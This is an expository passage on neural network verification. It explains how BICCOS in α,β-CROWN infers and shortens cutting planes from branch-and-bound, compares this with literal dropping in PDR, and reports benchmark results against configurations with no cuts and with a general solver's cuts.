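BICCOS comes closer to PDR because it shortens what it learns. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, developed it as part of α,β-CROWN. It gives each unstable neuron a variable z, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The clause "neuron 1 or neuron 3 is active" becomes the inequality

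z1 + z3 ≥ 1.

A verifier can use this inequality, called a cut, before it has split either neuron. The relaxed problem allows each z to take any value between 0 and 1, and the cut excludes some combinations of these values, such as z1 = z3 = 0.3. This can tighten the bounds in many branches at once, whereas a clause in NeuralSAT forces a value only after all its other literals are false.

To shorten a cut, BICCOS estimates how much each split in a verified branch improved the bound. It then removes some of the least useful splits and recalculates the bound. If the property still holds, the cut can be shortened, and BICCOS tries to remove more splits. Suppose the proof for neurons 1 and 3 still works without the condition on neuron 1. The cut then becomes z3 ≥ 1, and the verifier can treat neuron 3 as active everywhere.

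This closely resembles dropping literals in PDR. Both algorithms start from one excluded case, remove conditions, and check that the exclusion is still valid. BICCOS has no steps, so unlike PDR it cannot assume that the system starts outside the excluded cube. This may matter little, since PDR did almost as well without the assumption. The larger difference is that a cut in BICCOS must be valid from the start for every input in the region, whereas PDR can provisionally use a clause that holds only for the first few steps.

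BICCOS also explores several shallow search trees before the main search. Each tree splits the neurons in a different order, so a cut from one can be useful in another. During the main search, BICCOS handles branches with few splits first, because these produce shorter cuts.

Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with two other configurations of α,β-CROWN, one without cuts and one with cuts from a general optimisation solver. The last column gives an upper limit on the number of properties any tool could prove.

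| Benchmark | No cuts | Solver's cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

BICCOS made modest but consistent gains on the larger networks, which have between 14 and 32 million parameters, too many for the general solver to find useful cuts. It gained more on a smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, proving 54.5% of images robust, compared with 47.5% without cuts and 49% with the solver's cuts. Much of that gain came from searching several trees first, so the order of the splits mattered as well as the length of the cuts.
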